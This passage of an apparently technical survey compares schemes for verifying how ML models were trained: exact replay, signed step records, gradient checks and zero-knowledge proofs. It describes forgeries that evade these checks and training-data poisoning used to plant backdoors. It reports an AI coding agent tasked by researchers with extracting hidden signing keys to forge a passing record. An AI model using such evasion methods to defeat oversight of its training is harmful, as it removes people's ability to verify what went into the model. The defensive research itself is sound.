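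With smaller synthetic sets, the verifier often chose wrongly. A forged record beat the honest one in six of the 16 combinations of network, dataset and set size. In the worst case, with 100 synthetic images and a simple network on CIFAR-10, the best forgery had almost twice the accuracy of the honest record. In a real dispute the verifier does not know which record is honest, so she cannot tell from the result whether her set was large enough.

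The margins were generally wider for larger networks and for CIFAR-100. Chang and colleagues take this as a good sign for commercial models, but the largest network they tested was ResNet-34, which is small by current standards. They expect language models to be harder, because most trajectory-matching methods are for images and the verifier's computation grows with the model. They also did not test a forger who designs a record to defeat this check.

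Chang and colleagues have already beaten another scheme that relies only on checkpoints. The scheme compares six statistical properties of the training record, and they forged a record by training backwards on false labels. When the checkpoints were five epochs apart, the honest and forged records had the same values for five properties. The sixth, the largest distance between consecutive checkpoints, should be smaller for an honest record, but it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forged one.

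Trajectory matching also gives only a ranking. Chang and colleagues set no minimum accuracy that a genuine record must reach, so if the real owner does not come forward, the verifier will choose the best forgery.

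## Repairs that reduce the tolerance or add other checks, 2024–2026

The infinitesimal update attack works only if the verifier's tolerance is above zero, because its checkpoints never exactly match what she gets when she replays the logged steps. Several groups have therefore tried to make training repeat exactly on different machines, so that she can reject any difference. Others accept some noise but compare gradients, or replay only part of the model. None of these groups reports testing its scheme against the published forgeries of proof-of-learning logs.

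### Exact replay by logging how numbers round

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh get different GPUs to produce the same results by rounding away differences in the last digits. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

Rounding alone is not enough, because nearly equal results can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If both GPUs round to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on one becomes 2 and 2.5001 on the other becomes 3. The trainer therefore logs the direction of each rounding, and the auditor rounds the same way when repeating the run.

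The verifier should not copy the trainer's rounding direction every time. If the trainer gets 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, but the verifier gets 3.0001, copying "up" would give 4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when his result is far enough from the nearest rounded value. Otherwise, he logs that the verifier should round as usual.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare using three models of NVIDIA GPU. The weights were identical for every pair of GPUs. The method assumes a limit on how far two GPUs' results can differ in a single operation, and the researchers estimated this limit by experiment. An honest trainer whose hardware exceeded it could fail the audit.

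A ResNet-50 step took 24 seconds without rounding or logging, compared with 28 seconds for the trainer and 31 for the auditor. For GPT-2, the times were 8, 11 and 13.5 seconds. The researchers also list slow high-precision arithmetic as a limitation.

Storage is a bigger problem. Each log entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte ($3^5 = 243$, and a byte has 256 values). Even after further compression, the log for one step takes 18 to 20 megabytes for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 for ResNet-50. GPT-2's log is much smaller than its 117 million weights, which take 468 megabytes at four bytes each. But ResNet-50's log for one step is about as large as the model, so a run of 78,000 steps would need about 7 terabytes, a hundred times as much as saving the weights every 100 steps. The auditor uses almost none of this log, because she has to correct only 20 to 25 values per step,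 fewer than one in ten million, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

### Finding the first disagreement

With exact replay, the two parties can compare hashes instead of weights. Each party hashes the weights at regular checkpoints and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which every node is the hash of the two nodes below it. The hash at the top, called the root, commits its owner to the whole run.

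If the roots match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the parties compare the two hashes below the root, follow the first branch that differs, and repeat this to the bottom of the tree. For 780 checkpoints this takes about ten rounds. The parties end at two neighbouring checkpoints, where they agree on the first but not the second. A judge with little computing power can then replay the interval between them to see who is wrong.

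The auditor has to repeat the entire run to build her tree, which takes far more computation than checking a sample, but she will detect even a single invalid step. A client who hires several auditors needs only one of them to be honest.

A dishonest trainer might still falsify the rounding log. If he knows which GPU the auditor uses, he can find values that lie near a rounding boundary on that GPU and choose which way each one rounds. With $n$ such values he can choose among $2^n$ models, though all of them come from the agreed data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues found that models trained on different GPUs ended 1.1 apart on average, while models trained with different data orders ended 133 apart. They argue that a client who would accept any data order has little reason to worry about rounding. But they measured accidental differences and leave deliberate manipulation to later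 work.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the rounding log by making every machine do its additions in the same order. Its software slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30 percent and the training of a Llama language model with a billion weights by about 60 percent.

In their protocol, a client gives the same job to two or more providers. If the results differ, a referee finds the first training step on which the providers disagree, and then the first operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. She recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The providers have to repeat some training to narrow down the dispute. With 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they repeat

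$$\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20^2} + \frac{1}{20^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{19}$$

of the run, or about 5 percent. The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. Providers who all return the same wrong result cause no dispute, so the referee never looks.

Donaghy and colleagues used the same software for their language model, after extending it to ordinary processors and Apple chips. Their rule is to make every machine behave like the least capable one. Apple's GPUs, for example, treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so the other machines have to do the same. The order of the training text also could not depend on the number of GPUs, because an auditor with a single GPU had to be able to reproduce it.

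No single auditor could afford to repeat this run, so many volunteers each replay a few steps and together cover all of them. Complete coverage matters most for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can be enough to plant one, and that checking only part of the run could miss them.

### What exact agreement rules out

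The infinitesimal update attack gets past a fixed tolerance by adding checkpoints, which bring the logged weights closer to the replayed ones but do not make them equal. To pass an exact check, the logged training must produce the logged changes in the weights, and training at a near-zero learning rate does not lead to the stolen weights. The small-gradient attack fails an exact check for the same reason.

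An exact check still covers only the steps that somebody replays, so on its own it does not stop the blindfold top-Q attack.

Exact agreement shows only that the logged data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. Every step would still match if the run started from the stolen weights or used a loss function that pulled the model towards them. The steps would also match if a contractor added his own data and logged it correctly.

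Exact replay therefore does not replace the repairs that take the choice of starting weights, data and settings away from the prover.

Even with a shared seed, different GPUs can produce different random numbers. Srivastava and colleagues found that five GPU models produced the same numbers from the same seed only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. For longer lists, the oldest GPU produced different ones. The researchers solved this by joining shorter lists together.

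### A signed record of every step

*Training Witnesses* (September 2026), by Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma, proposes doing most of the checking during training. The method is meant to show which data went into a model and that nothing else did. An attesting program on the trainer's own computer records every step and immediately replays a random few. Each replay should give identical results because it uses the same hardware and software as the original step. The verifier later checks the record without having to train anything.

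The first entry contains hashes of the starting weights and of the training function. The system also limits the size of that function, because a large enough program could have training data hidden inside it. The attesting program then handles each step as follows:

1. Before the step, it records hashes of the data batch, the optimizer's internal state and a projection of the weights (a much shorter summary).
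2. After the step, it records the same for the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record and a number unique to the run, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If this is below the checking rate, which was 0.01 in the main experiments, it replays the step.
4. In a replay, it compares the optimizer state, the projection and one randomly chosen weight.
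5. It adds the hash of the previous record, signs the new one and replaces the signing key.

The program decides whether to replay a step only after the trainer has committed to that step's result. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so the trainer cannot later change or remove a record without breaking the chain.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would take too long, which is why the program uses a projection. It multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns, and hashes the product:

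$$r = \theta Q, \qquad Q^{\mathsf{T}} Q = I$$

Under the second equation, the columns of $Q$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. A row of 2,048 weights might shrink to 21 numbers this way.

Many changes to the row would leave those 21 numbers the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter at least 22 weights. Any 21 rows of a randomly chosen $Q$ are linearly independent, so changes to 21 or fewer weights cannot cancel out. This minimum makes the check of a single random weight more likely to catch a cheat that the projection misses.

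### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem limits the chance that the verifier accepts a record containing at least $m$ invalid steps. Leaving out the negligible chance that somebody breaks the cryptography, the limit is

$$\left(1 - \frac{p\,g}{N}\right)^m$$

where $p$ is the checking rate, $N$ is the number of weights in the model, and $g$ is the smallest number of altered weights that can escape the projection.

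For a large model, this guarantee is extremely weak. With $p = 0.01$, $N$ = 2 billion and $g = 22$, the theorem guarantees a 95 percent chance of detection only after about 27 billion invalid steps. The guarantee is this weak because it must cover the worst case, in which a cheat alters just 22 weights in exactly the way the projection misses.

Training on undeclared data normally changes most of the weights, and a replay almost always reveals this through the projection. The usual formula for random checks then applies, and $m$ invalid steps all go undetected with probability $0.99^m$. The system therefore catches at least one invalid step about 95 percent of the time when there are 300, but only about 10 percent of the time when there are ten. Liu and Sharma report detection rates close to their theoretical estimates, which must refer to this ordinary case rather than the worst-case limit.

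They also argue that a cheater cannot just repeat the run until one passes, since at a checking rate of 1 percent he would need about 100 complete runs. That figure assumes about 460 invalid steps, and a cheater with only one would pass on the first try 99 percent of the time. The verifier registers every attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure, which should discourage anyone with many invalid steps from trying repeatedly.

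The proof assumes exact arithmetic in the projection. More importantly, it assumes that the trainer cannot forge the attesting program's output. In the theoretical version, a cryptographic proof guarantees that the program ran correctly. The working version instead relies on obfuscation, with the signing keys hidden inside a scrambled program on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign a false record, and the theorem would not protect the verifier.

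The evidence for this assumption is thin. The researchers gave their software to an AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to work out the algorithm and produce a false record that would pass. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. The researchers say this was not a full professional audit and describe their protection for the parts written in Python as best-effort.

### Overhead and tests of the witness system

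Training a language model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, with 1 percent of steps replayed, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The program saves time by copying the optimizer state while the GPU runs the next calculation. It saves memory by subtracting the update from the later weights to recover the earlier ones, instead of keeping two copies of the model.

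Liu and Sharma tested detection by replacing, adding or removing training text. At a checking rate of 1 percent, the system caught almost every run that changed as much text as earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. They spread the changes evenly over each run. The same amount of changed text would be much harder to catch with random checks if it were packed into a few steps.

They also tested whether an attacker could train honestly and then alter the finished model without changing its projection, which is public. Starting from a model with 100 million weights, they searched for new weights that minimise

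$$D_{\text{train}} - \lambda D_{\text{mal}} + \text{change in the projection}$$

Here $D_{\text{train}}$ measures how much the model's predictions change on ordinary training text, and $D_{\text{mal}}$ measures how much they change on text the attacker has chosen. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much $D_{\text{mal}}$ matters to the attacker. The last term measures changes in units of a small tolerance, about one part in 100,000. One version also restricted every adjustment to directions that leave the projection unchanged.

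The projection exposed every altered model reported. Trying to keep the projection unchanged also made it harder to alter the chosen predictions without damaging the ordinary ones.

This result is less reassuring than it looks. In exact arithmetic, adjustments restricted to those directions would not change the projection, so the detections in that version presumably came from rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. The system also records an ordinary hash of all the weights, which protects a released model better because any alteration to the weights would change the hash.

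Nobody has published an attack on the system. Its designers want it to work for fine-tuning, so they make no claim about the starting weights and leave the verifier to inspect them. In an ownership dispute, the verifier would need separate evidence that those weights were not already the stolen model.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, accept hardware noise but measure it differently. The verifier replays an interval to get her own version of the final weights. She then computes the gradient on the same batch at both her weights and the logged ones, and compares the two gradients number by number.

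They prefer gradients because two weight changes of the same size can affect the model very differently. If the loss curves sharply in one direction and gently in another, a step of the same length changes the gradient much more in the first direction. They sort the differences and record 23 percentiles, from the first to the hundredth, for both absolute and relative differences, because a single distance could hide a large change in a few numbers.

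To set the tolerance, the researchers replay honest training on several types of GPU, find the percentiles of the largest differences, and triple them. An interval passes only if all 46 values are within their limits. Before they were tripled, the limits rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps. With the tripled limits, the highest rejection rate was 1.1 percent, which occurred when the researchers applied limits from one dataset to another.

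The limits come from the first steps of training but apply to the whole run, so they are too loose for later steps. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in the 2021 tolerance.

Su and colleagues first tested four ways of cutting corners:

- leaving out a tenth of each batch;
- reusing an old gradient;
- calculating in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision;
- slightly changing the input data.

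The verifier caught every instance in the intervals she replayed. They then tested a better-informed attacker, who does the training but adds a pull towards a wrong answer to each gradient:

$$G_{\text{adv}} = G_{\text{normal}} + \lambda\, G_{\text{target}}$$

He searches for the largest $\lambda$ that still passes the check. For each model, the researchers chose the 100 examples on which it was closest to changing its answer, so the attack had the best chance of succeeding. They ran the same attack against a limit on the Euclidean distance between weights, as in the 2021 protocol. The table gives the share of answers that the attacker changed:

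| Check and model | 1-step interval | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights, BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Distance between weights, Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| Distance between weights, ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient percentiles, all three models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is good evidence that gradient percentiles are stricter than distance against a trainer who interferes with real training. The evidence is weaker for a forger who does no training, because Su and colleagues cite the paper by Fang and colleagues but did not run its forgeries. The protocol by Su and colleagues publishes the initial model, data and learning rate in advance, so a forger could not choose a near-zero rate to log. Whether interpolated checkpoints would stay within the gradient limits remains untested.

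Saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes for a million-step run that fine-tunes 25 million weights. If five verifiers each replay 5 percent of the intervals between saves, the whole system adds 14.3 percent to the computation.

At that rate, a single altered interval goes undetected 95 percent of the time, so the scheme relies on a deposit that a provider loses if caught. It also requires that most verifiers be honest and that the limits be calibrated honestly. It does not cover attacks on the optimizer's internal state.

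### Gradient statistics and random replay

In *SciCheck* (November 2026), Nguyen and colleagues combine a statistical test with random replay. The verifier trains her own reference model with the prover's settings. She then uses a neural network to compare statistics from each step of the prover's run, such as the size and spread of the gradient, with those from her own.

One of these statistics, the effective signal, measures how far the numbers in a gradient agree in sign. It is the square of their mean divided by the mean of their squares:

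$$\eta = \frac{\bar{g}^2}{\overline{g^2}}$$

If a dishonest trainer flips the sign of a random share $s$ of the numbers, the mean shrinks on average to $1-2s$ times its honest value, while the squares stay the same. The effective signal falls to $(1-2s)^2$ of its honest value, which is 64 percent for $s = 0.1$ and 16 percent for $s = 0.3$. In the experiments, this check caught every run with 30 percent of signs flipped. With 10 percent flipped, it caught 29 percent of runs on one of the three networks and none on the other two.

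The statistical test cannot reliably detect fabricated training. Nguyen and colleagues filled in the missing steps with genuine statistics from earlier in the run, plus a little noise. In comparisons between a fabricated run and an honest one, the detectors scored the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

Replay did nearly all the useful work. The verifier replays ten random segments of 50 steps each, from $w$ to her own result $\hat{w}$, and compares it with the logged result $w'$:

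$$e = \frac{\|\hat{w} - w'\|}{\|\hat{w} - w\|}$$

Whoever produces a reference run replays it, and the tolerance is ten times the largest error found. For the convolutional network, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across reference runs because some GPU operations did not repeat exactly.

Dividing by the distance the replay moves has much the same effect as the relative tolerance of Fang and colleagues. In the interpolated log from the earlier example, the error is about eight times the replay's movement, so the log should fail even at a threshold of 0.84. This is only a calculation, and Nguyen and colleagues say they did not evaluate forgers who design logs to pass replay. Their fabricated runs repeated the last genuine checkpoint, which gives an error of exactly 1. They also tested sign flipping and false labels, and the replay caught every such run.

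The protocol also does not check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, or that the last one ends at the submitted model. A prover could therefore log one run and submit a model from another. Comparing the hashes at these points would fix this. The paper acknowledges the gap but leaves the fix to a full implementation.

Checking a run takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier has to train her reference model. Replaying the ten segments takes less than 1.5 seconds for these small networks, which have at most 500,000 weights.

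### Replaying only the last layers

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), short for proof-of-training-steps, describes a way to check a language model during training. After a step, the auditor repeats it from the same starting weights, with the same data and settings, but updates only the model's last layers. The auditor then measures the Euclidean distance between the resulting layers and the trainer's.

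Checking only the last layers saves computation because the gradient calculation starts at the output and works backwards. The auditor needs the full forward pass but only the beginning of the backward pass. The forward pass is about a third of a training step, so she can save at most about two thirds of the computation, which fits the reported result that checking was up to three times faster than training.

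The tolerance comes from the spread of distances between repeated honest runs. It can be small because the trainer and auditor are assumed to have identical hardware. The auditor compares only the last layers, so the scheme also depends on any interference showing up there.

Seddik and colleagues tested it on backdoors in four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. For three of them, the distance rose clearly when about 10 percent of a batch was poisoned, even when the auditor checked only the final layer. For Llama 3.2, the distance rose clearly only when 50 percent was poisoned, but checking a few more layers made smaller amounts detectable. When the trainer secretly ran three extra poisoned steps, the distance more than tripled. Checking several steps at once worked less well for Llama 3.2, because errors built up while the earlier layers stayed fixed.

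They did not test their scheme against any proof-of-learning forgery. It keeps a fixed limit on distance, which the infinitesimal update attack exploits. But the auditor checks steps as they happen, before there are finished weights for a forger to aim at. This makes the scheme suitable for supervising a trainer, but not for settling who owns a finished model.

| Scheme | What the verifier compares | Tolerance | Whom or what she must trust | Attacks tested |
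|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Hashes of the weights over the whole run | None | One honest auditor; a limit on differences between GPUs | None; tests covered honest agreement and cost |
| Arun and colleagues | Hashes, down to a single operation | None | One honest provider | None; tests covered cost |
| *Training Witnesses* | Hashed projections, optimizer state and one random weight in replayed steps | None in replay; about $10^{-5}$ in tests of the projection | The attesting program | Changed data, changed weights, optimisation against the projection |
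| Su and colleagues | Percentiles of gradient differences | Three times the honest limits | Honest majority of verifiers, honest calibration, deposits | Four shortcuts and a targeted change to gradients |
| *SciCheck* | Gradient statistics; weights after random segments | Ten times the verifier's own largest error, relative to movement | An honest verifier and unpredictable choice of segments | Flipped signs, false labels, simple fabrication |
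| Seddik and colleagues | Weights of the last layers after one step | Set from the spread of honest runs | An honest auditor with identical hardware | Backdoors and up to three hidden steps |

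## Cryptographic proofs of training and what they guarantee

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a stated training computation, run on committed data, produced the stated weights. A theorem rules out proofs of false statements by any forger with realistic computing power, including one using a method nobody has thought of yet, whereas replay checks have been tested against particular forgeries. Because the theorem rules out only proofs of false statements, a proof's value in an ownership dispute depends on exactly what the prover must prove. Producing a proof takes far more computation than training, and researchers have done it only for small models or for small trainable parts of large ones.

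### Tested attacks and soundness theorems

The case for proof-of-learning was based on the forgeries its designers had tried. Fang and colleagues describe this approach as giving up rigorous guarantees to get a method that works on deep networks.

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, define security without listing attacks. They treat training as a public algorithm $C$ that turns data and random choices into a model. The prover commits to the data and the random choices, trains the model, and hands over a commitment to the model together with a proof. The scheme is sound if, for every forger whose running time is at most polynomial in a security parameter $\lambda$,

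$$\Pr\big[\text{the verifier accepts and } \text{model}^* \neq C(\text{data}, \text{rand})\big] \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\text{model}^*$ is the model the forger submits, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$, as $2^{-\lambda}$ does. If each attempt had a $2^{-128}$ chance of success, a forger who made a billion attempts a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of succeeding.

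Cryptographers usually prove such a theorem by showing that any successful forgery method could be turned into an algorithm for solving a simpler problem, such as finding two inputs with the same hash. The guarantee then depends on that problem being hard, not on assumptions about how neural networks learn.

Soundness also differs from the 2021 security claim, which is that forging a proof-of-learning is supposed to take at least as much work as training. Garg and colleagues write that they do not care how long a forger takes, as long as the time is polynomial. They add that nobody should be able to create a proof without performing the computation, but their definition requires only that the model be the correct result. Finding a quicker way to compute the same result would not violate soundness, because the statement being proved would still be true.

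A zero-knowledge proof also hides the data and the weights. Formally, a program that has never seen either can produce output that no efficient test can distinguish from a real proof. A verifier who instead replays training needs the batches and checkpoints for every step she repeats.

### How a training step becomes equations

Most proof systems work in a finite field, typically the whole numbers from 0 to $q-1$ for some prime $q$, where results wrap around at $q$. Addition and multiplication are exact, and the order of additions does not affect the result, so the rounding noise that forced Jia and colleagues to allow a tolerance does not arise.

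The prover has to translate the weights into this arithmetic. Garg and colleagues use fixed-point numbers, which means multiplying each value by $2^m$ and storing the result as a whole number. With $m = 4$, the numbers 1.5 and 0.25 become 24 and 4. Their product is 96, which has the factor of 16 in it twice, so the prover divides by 16 and gets 6, which stands for 0.375. Division with rounding is not a field operation, but the prover can supply the answer and prove an equation instead:

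$$96 = 16 \times 6 + 0$$

He must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 15, because otherwise many wrong answers would satisfy the equation.

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, which a verifier can check faster than she can repeat it. Suppose that the prover claims $C = AB$ for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns. Computing the product in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In Freivalds' algorithm, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

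$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes about three million. If the claimed product is wrong, the test passes with probability at most one divided by the size of the field. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, use a related technique called the sumcheck protocol. The prover commits to his matrices and describes each as a polynomial, and the verifier asks for values at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at so few points that a false product will almost certainly show up.

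The steps between the multiplications are harder. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and no short formula of additions and multiplications does that. Sun and colleagues have the prover supply two extra values for each input $Z$: its absolute value $Z'$, and a sign $S$ that is 1 if $Z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Three equations then cover ReLU in both directions:

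$$Z = Z'(2S - 1), \qquad A = Z'S, \qquad G_Z = G_A S$$

The output is $A$, and $G_A$ and $G_Z$ are the gradients after and before ReLU on the way back through the network. For $Z = -3$, the prover supplies $Z' = 3$ and $S = 0$, so both the output and the gradient are zero, as they should be. The verifier combines the equations with a random number $r$:

$$\big(Z - Z'(2S-1)\big) + \big(A - Z'S\big)\,r + \big(G_Z - G_A S\big)\,r^2 = 0$$

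If any of the three is false, this is a nonzero polynomial in $r$ of degree at most two, so it has at most two roots. In a field of $2^{128}$ elements, a random $r$ is one of those roots with probability at most $2^{-127}$.

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) uses lookup tables for smoother functions such as tanh, and the prover shows that each input-output pair is in the table. The weight update is easy to prove because it only subtracts a multiple of the gradient.

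All these checks depend on the prover committing to his numbers before he learns $r$. In a live exchange, the verifier picks $r$ after the prover commits. To produce a proof that anyone can check later, the prover can instead hash everything he has committed to and use the hash as $r$. This is the Fiat–Shamir transform.

The proof covers the fixed-point run, whose weights will differ from those of an ordinary run on a GPU. An owner who has already trained a model in floating-point arithmetic therefore can't use such a system to prove that training run afterwards. Garg and colleagues also replace the curved activation function of logistic regression with three straight pieces. They say that such changes are common in privacy-preserving machine learning and have little effect on accuracy.

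### Joining the steps

Separate proofs for each of 78,000 steps would be long and tedious to check, so Sun and colleagues prove many steps together. Their method already requires commitments at every ReLU, which split the computation into pieces that the prover can handle in any order. The prover stacks similar matrices from different layers and steps and proves the whole stack with one argument, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of pieces.

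Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, use recursion in a system called Kaizen. Each new proof covers one more training step and also the fact that the previous proof was valid:

1. The proof for step 1 establishes that $W_1$ follows from $W_0$.
2. The proof for step 2 establishes that $W_2$ follows from $W_1$, and that the prover holds a valid proof for step 1.
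3. The proof for step 3 does the same with $W_3$ and the proof for step 2, and so on.

The verifier needs only the last proof. In Kaizen, this proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of training steps. The prover does not have to decide in advance how long to train. However, the computation it must prove at every step includes checking a proof, and Abbaszadeh and colleagues put much of their effort into reducing this extra work. They report a prover 43 times faster than one using generic recursive proofs.

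### The published forgeries against a complete proof

Whether each proof-of-learning forgery works against a complete proof of training depends on whether it would make the proved statement false. The answers follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

The infinitesimal update attack and the small-gradient attack fail, as they do against exact replay. In fixed-point arithmetic with $m = 16$, the smallest change in a weight is about 0.000015. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a gradient of ordinary size, the update rounds to zero, so a log in which the weights move towards the stolen model is false at every step.

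A complete proof also covers every step, so both the blindfold top-Q attack and a log spliced together from two honest runs fail. A proof that covers only a sample of steps loses this advantage. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove only a sample to reduce computation. The chance of catching a forger then follows the ordinary formula for random checks, however strong the cryptography is.

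In other forgeries, the statement being proved would be true, so a proof cannot rule them out any more than exact replay can. If the statement does not fix the starting weights, a thief can train the stolen model for a few more steps and prove that he did. Sorted starting weights cause a milder form of the same problem.

Altered data raise a similar issue. If the prover can commit to any data, soundness does not prevent the jump attack, though nobody has made that attack work, even against a verifier that allows some error.

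The remedy is to require the prover to prove a stronger statement. In the protocol of Garg and colleagues, the starting weights are public, and the prover commits to the data and the random choices. They also note that the verifier can supply the randomness, so that the prover can't choose it to his advantage. Sun and colleagues have the two parties agree beforehand on the architecture, optimizer, learning rates and number of steps, which also prevents the prover from choosing a short run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) goes further and ties the proof to a policy on permitted data. A prover who uses a forbidden example, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings has only a negligible probability of satisfying the proof's equations.

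If the statement being proved fixes the training data, initialization, batch order and settings, exact arithmetic allows only one final model. An attacker looking for a valid training path to stolen weights that takes little computation can then vary only the random seed, and only if the rules allow it. Without those restrictions, an attacker who found such a path, called a stochastic spoof, could give a valid proof of a true statement. It is an open question whether such a path exists, both for cryptographic proofs and for proof-of-learning.

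The training algorithm has to be visible too. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* notes that proofs of training generally reveal the procedure, because it is built into the public checking program. The paper treats this as a drawback, since companies often keep their procedures secret. In an ownership dispute it is useful, because the verifier could see a loss function that pulls the model towards the stolen weights.

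Even a proof of the most demanding statement does not establish who trained the model. A thief who has only the final weights cannot make a proof, but an employee who copies the data, the seed and the checkpoints can make one as easily as the owner, or present the owner's finished proof as his own. To decide between two people with valid proofs, the verifier still needs either a timestamp or, as in the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, a seed derived from the prover's identity.

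### What the proofs cost

Garg and colleagues measured proving time, verification time and proof size for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input feature. Their dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, or about 4 gigabytes. Training took about one second. The prover needed 3,690 seconds to process the data and another 518 to prove the training, and the verifier needed less than half a minute. The whole proof was less than 350 megabytes.

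The prover therefore spent about 4,200 times as long on the proof as on the training. Part of this overhead comes from using field arithmetic. The same training took 11.5 seconds in 128-bit field arithmetic, and the proof took about 370 times as long as that. These totals exclude a preparatory phase that the researchers did not time. Work on the data accounts for most of the total, and the prover can reuse that work when training another model on the same data.

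Later systems handle neural networks. The largest models in the measurements were trained with LoRA, a method that leaves a large language model unchanged and trains only a small set of added weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite VeriLoRA, a system that proves one LoRA training step for a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning the natural starting point for proofs of training, because only the added weights change.

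The last column of the table multiplies each measurement by 78,000, the number of steps in the ResNet-20 run. It shows only the rough scale, since none of the systems proved a run of that length.

| System | Model | Time to prove one step | 78,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 8 layers, 10 million weights, batches of 64 | under 1 second | under 22 hours |
| SUMMER | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 seconds | 63 days |
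| VeriLoRA | Added weights on a 13-billion-weight model | about 250 seconds | 226 days |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million weights, batches of 16 | 22 minutes | 3.3 years |

The models in the first and last rows have the same number of weights, but their times differ by a factor of more than 1,300 because they measure different things. VGG-11 is a convolutional network, which uses each weight many times per picture, and every Kaizen proof also covers all the steps before it. SUMMER also joins its steps, and its final proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to check. Checking these proofs is far less work for the verifier than replaying a quarter of the run, but the prover might have to wait months for a proof of a model that trains in an afternoon.

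### A projection for a model with 405 billion weights

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could work even for the largest models if the prover did not have to prove everything. They wrote their paper for governments that want to check how much computing power a company has used, and they quote an earlier estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They project that their own design would add between 2 and 10 percent to the trainer's costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Nobody has built the system, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years.

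In the design, the trainer first publishes a hash of the training specification, the data and the starting weights. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device on the network cables separately hashes the traffic between machines, so the trainer can't invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. The auditor later picks steps at random, and the trainer repeats them and proves that randomly chosen numbers in them are correct.

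The proof would cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed. This removes the need to train in fixed-point numbers but brings back the dependence on the order of additions. Freivalds' test no longer works, because $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ round differently even when the product is correct. The auditor therefore has to check individual entries, and each multiplication and addition inside an entry takes about 90 equations.

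One training step requires about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ equations, which would take about seven hours at the assumed speed of a billion a second on 1,024 GPUs. The scheme is practical only because the auditor challenges very few steps.

Sampling also weakens the guarantee. The auditor checks 4,605 entries of each matrix product, so she would almost certainly catch a change to 1 percent of the entries (the chance of missing it is $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$). But one of the products has about 34 million entries. If the trainer altered one of them, the auditor's chance of picking it would be about 0.014 percent, even if she had chosen to check that step. Small changes matter less for measuring computing power than for detecting a backdoor.

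Most of the estimated 2 to 10 percent overhead comes from making training repeat exactly. The researchers put this part at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. One common way of splitting a large model across GPUs is not yet deterministic at acceptable speed. The design also does not cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their weights at a time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done for a network with even a million weights. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

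*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes re-execution on isolated computers its first choice and calls zero-knowledge proofs a "tentative plan B", to be used if they mature. The *Training Witnesses* system, which uses random replays and hidden signing keys, is another compromise between replay and a full proof.

### Proving the result instead of the steps

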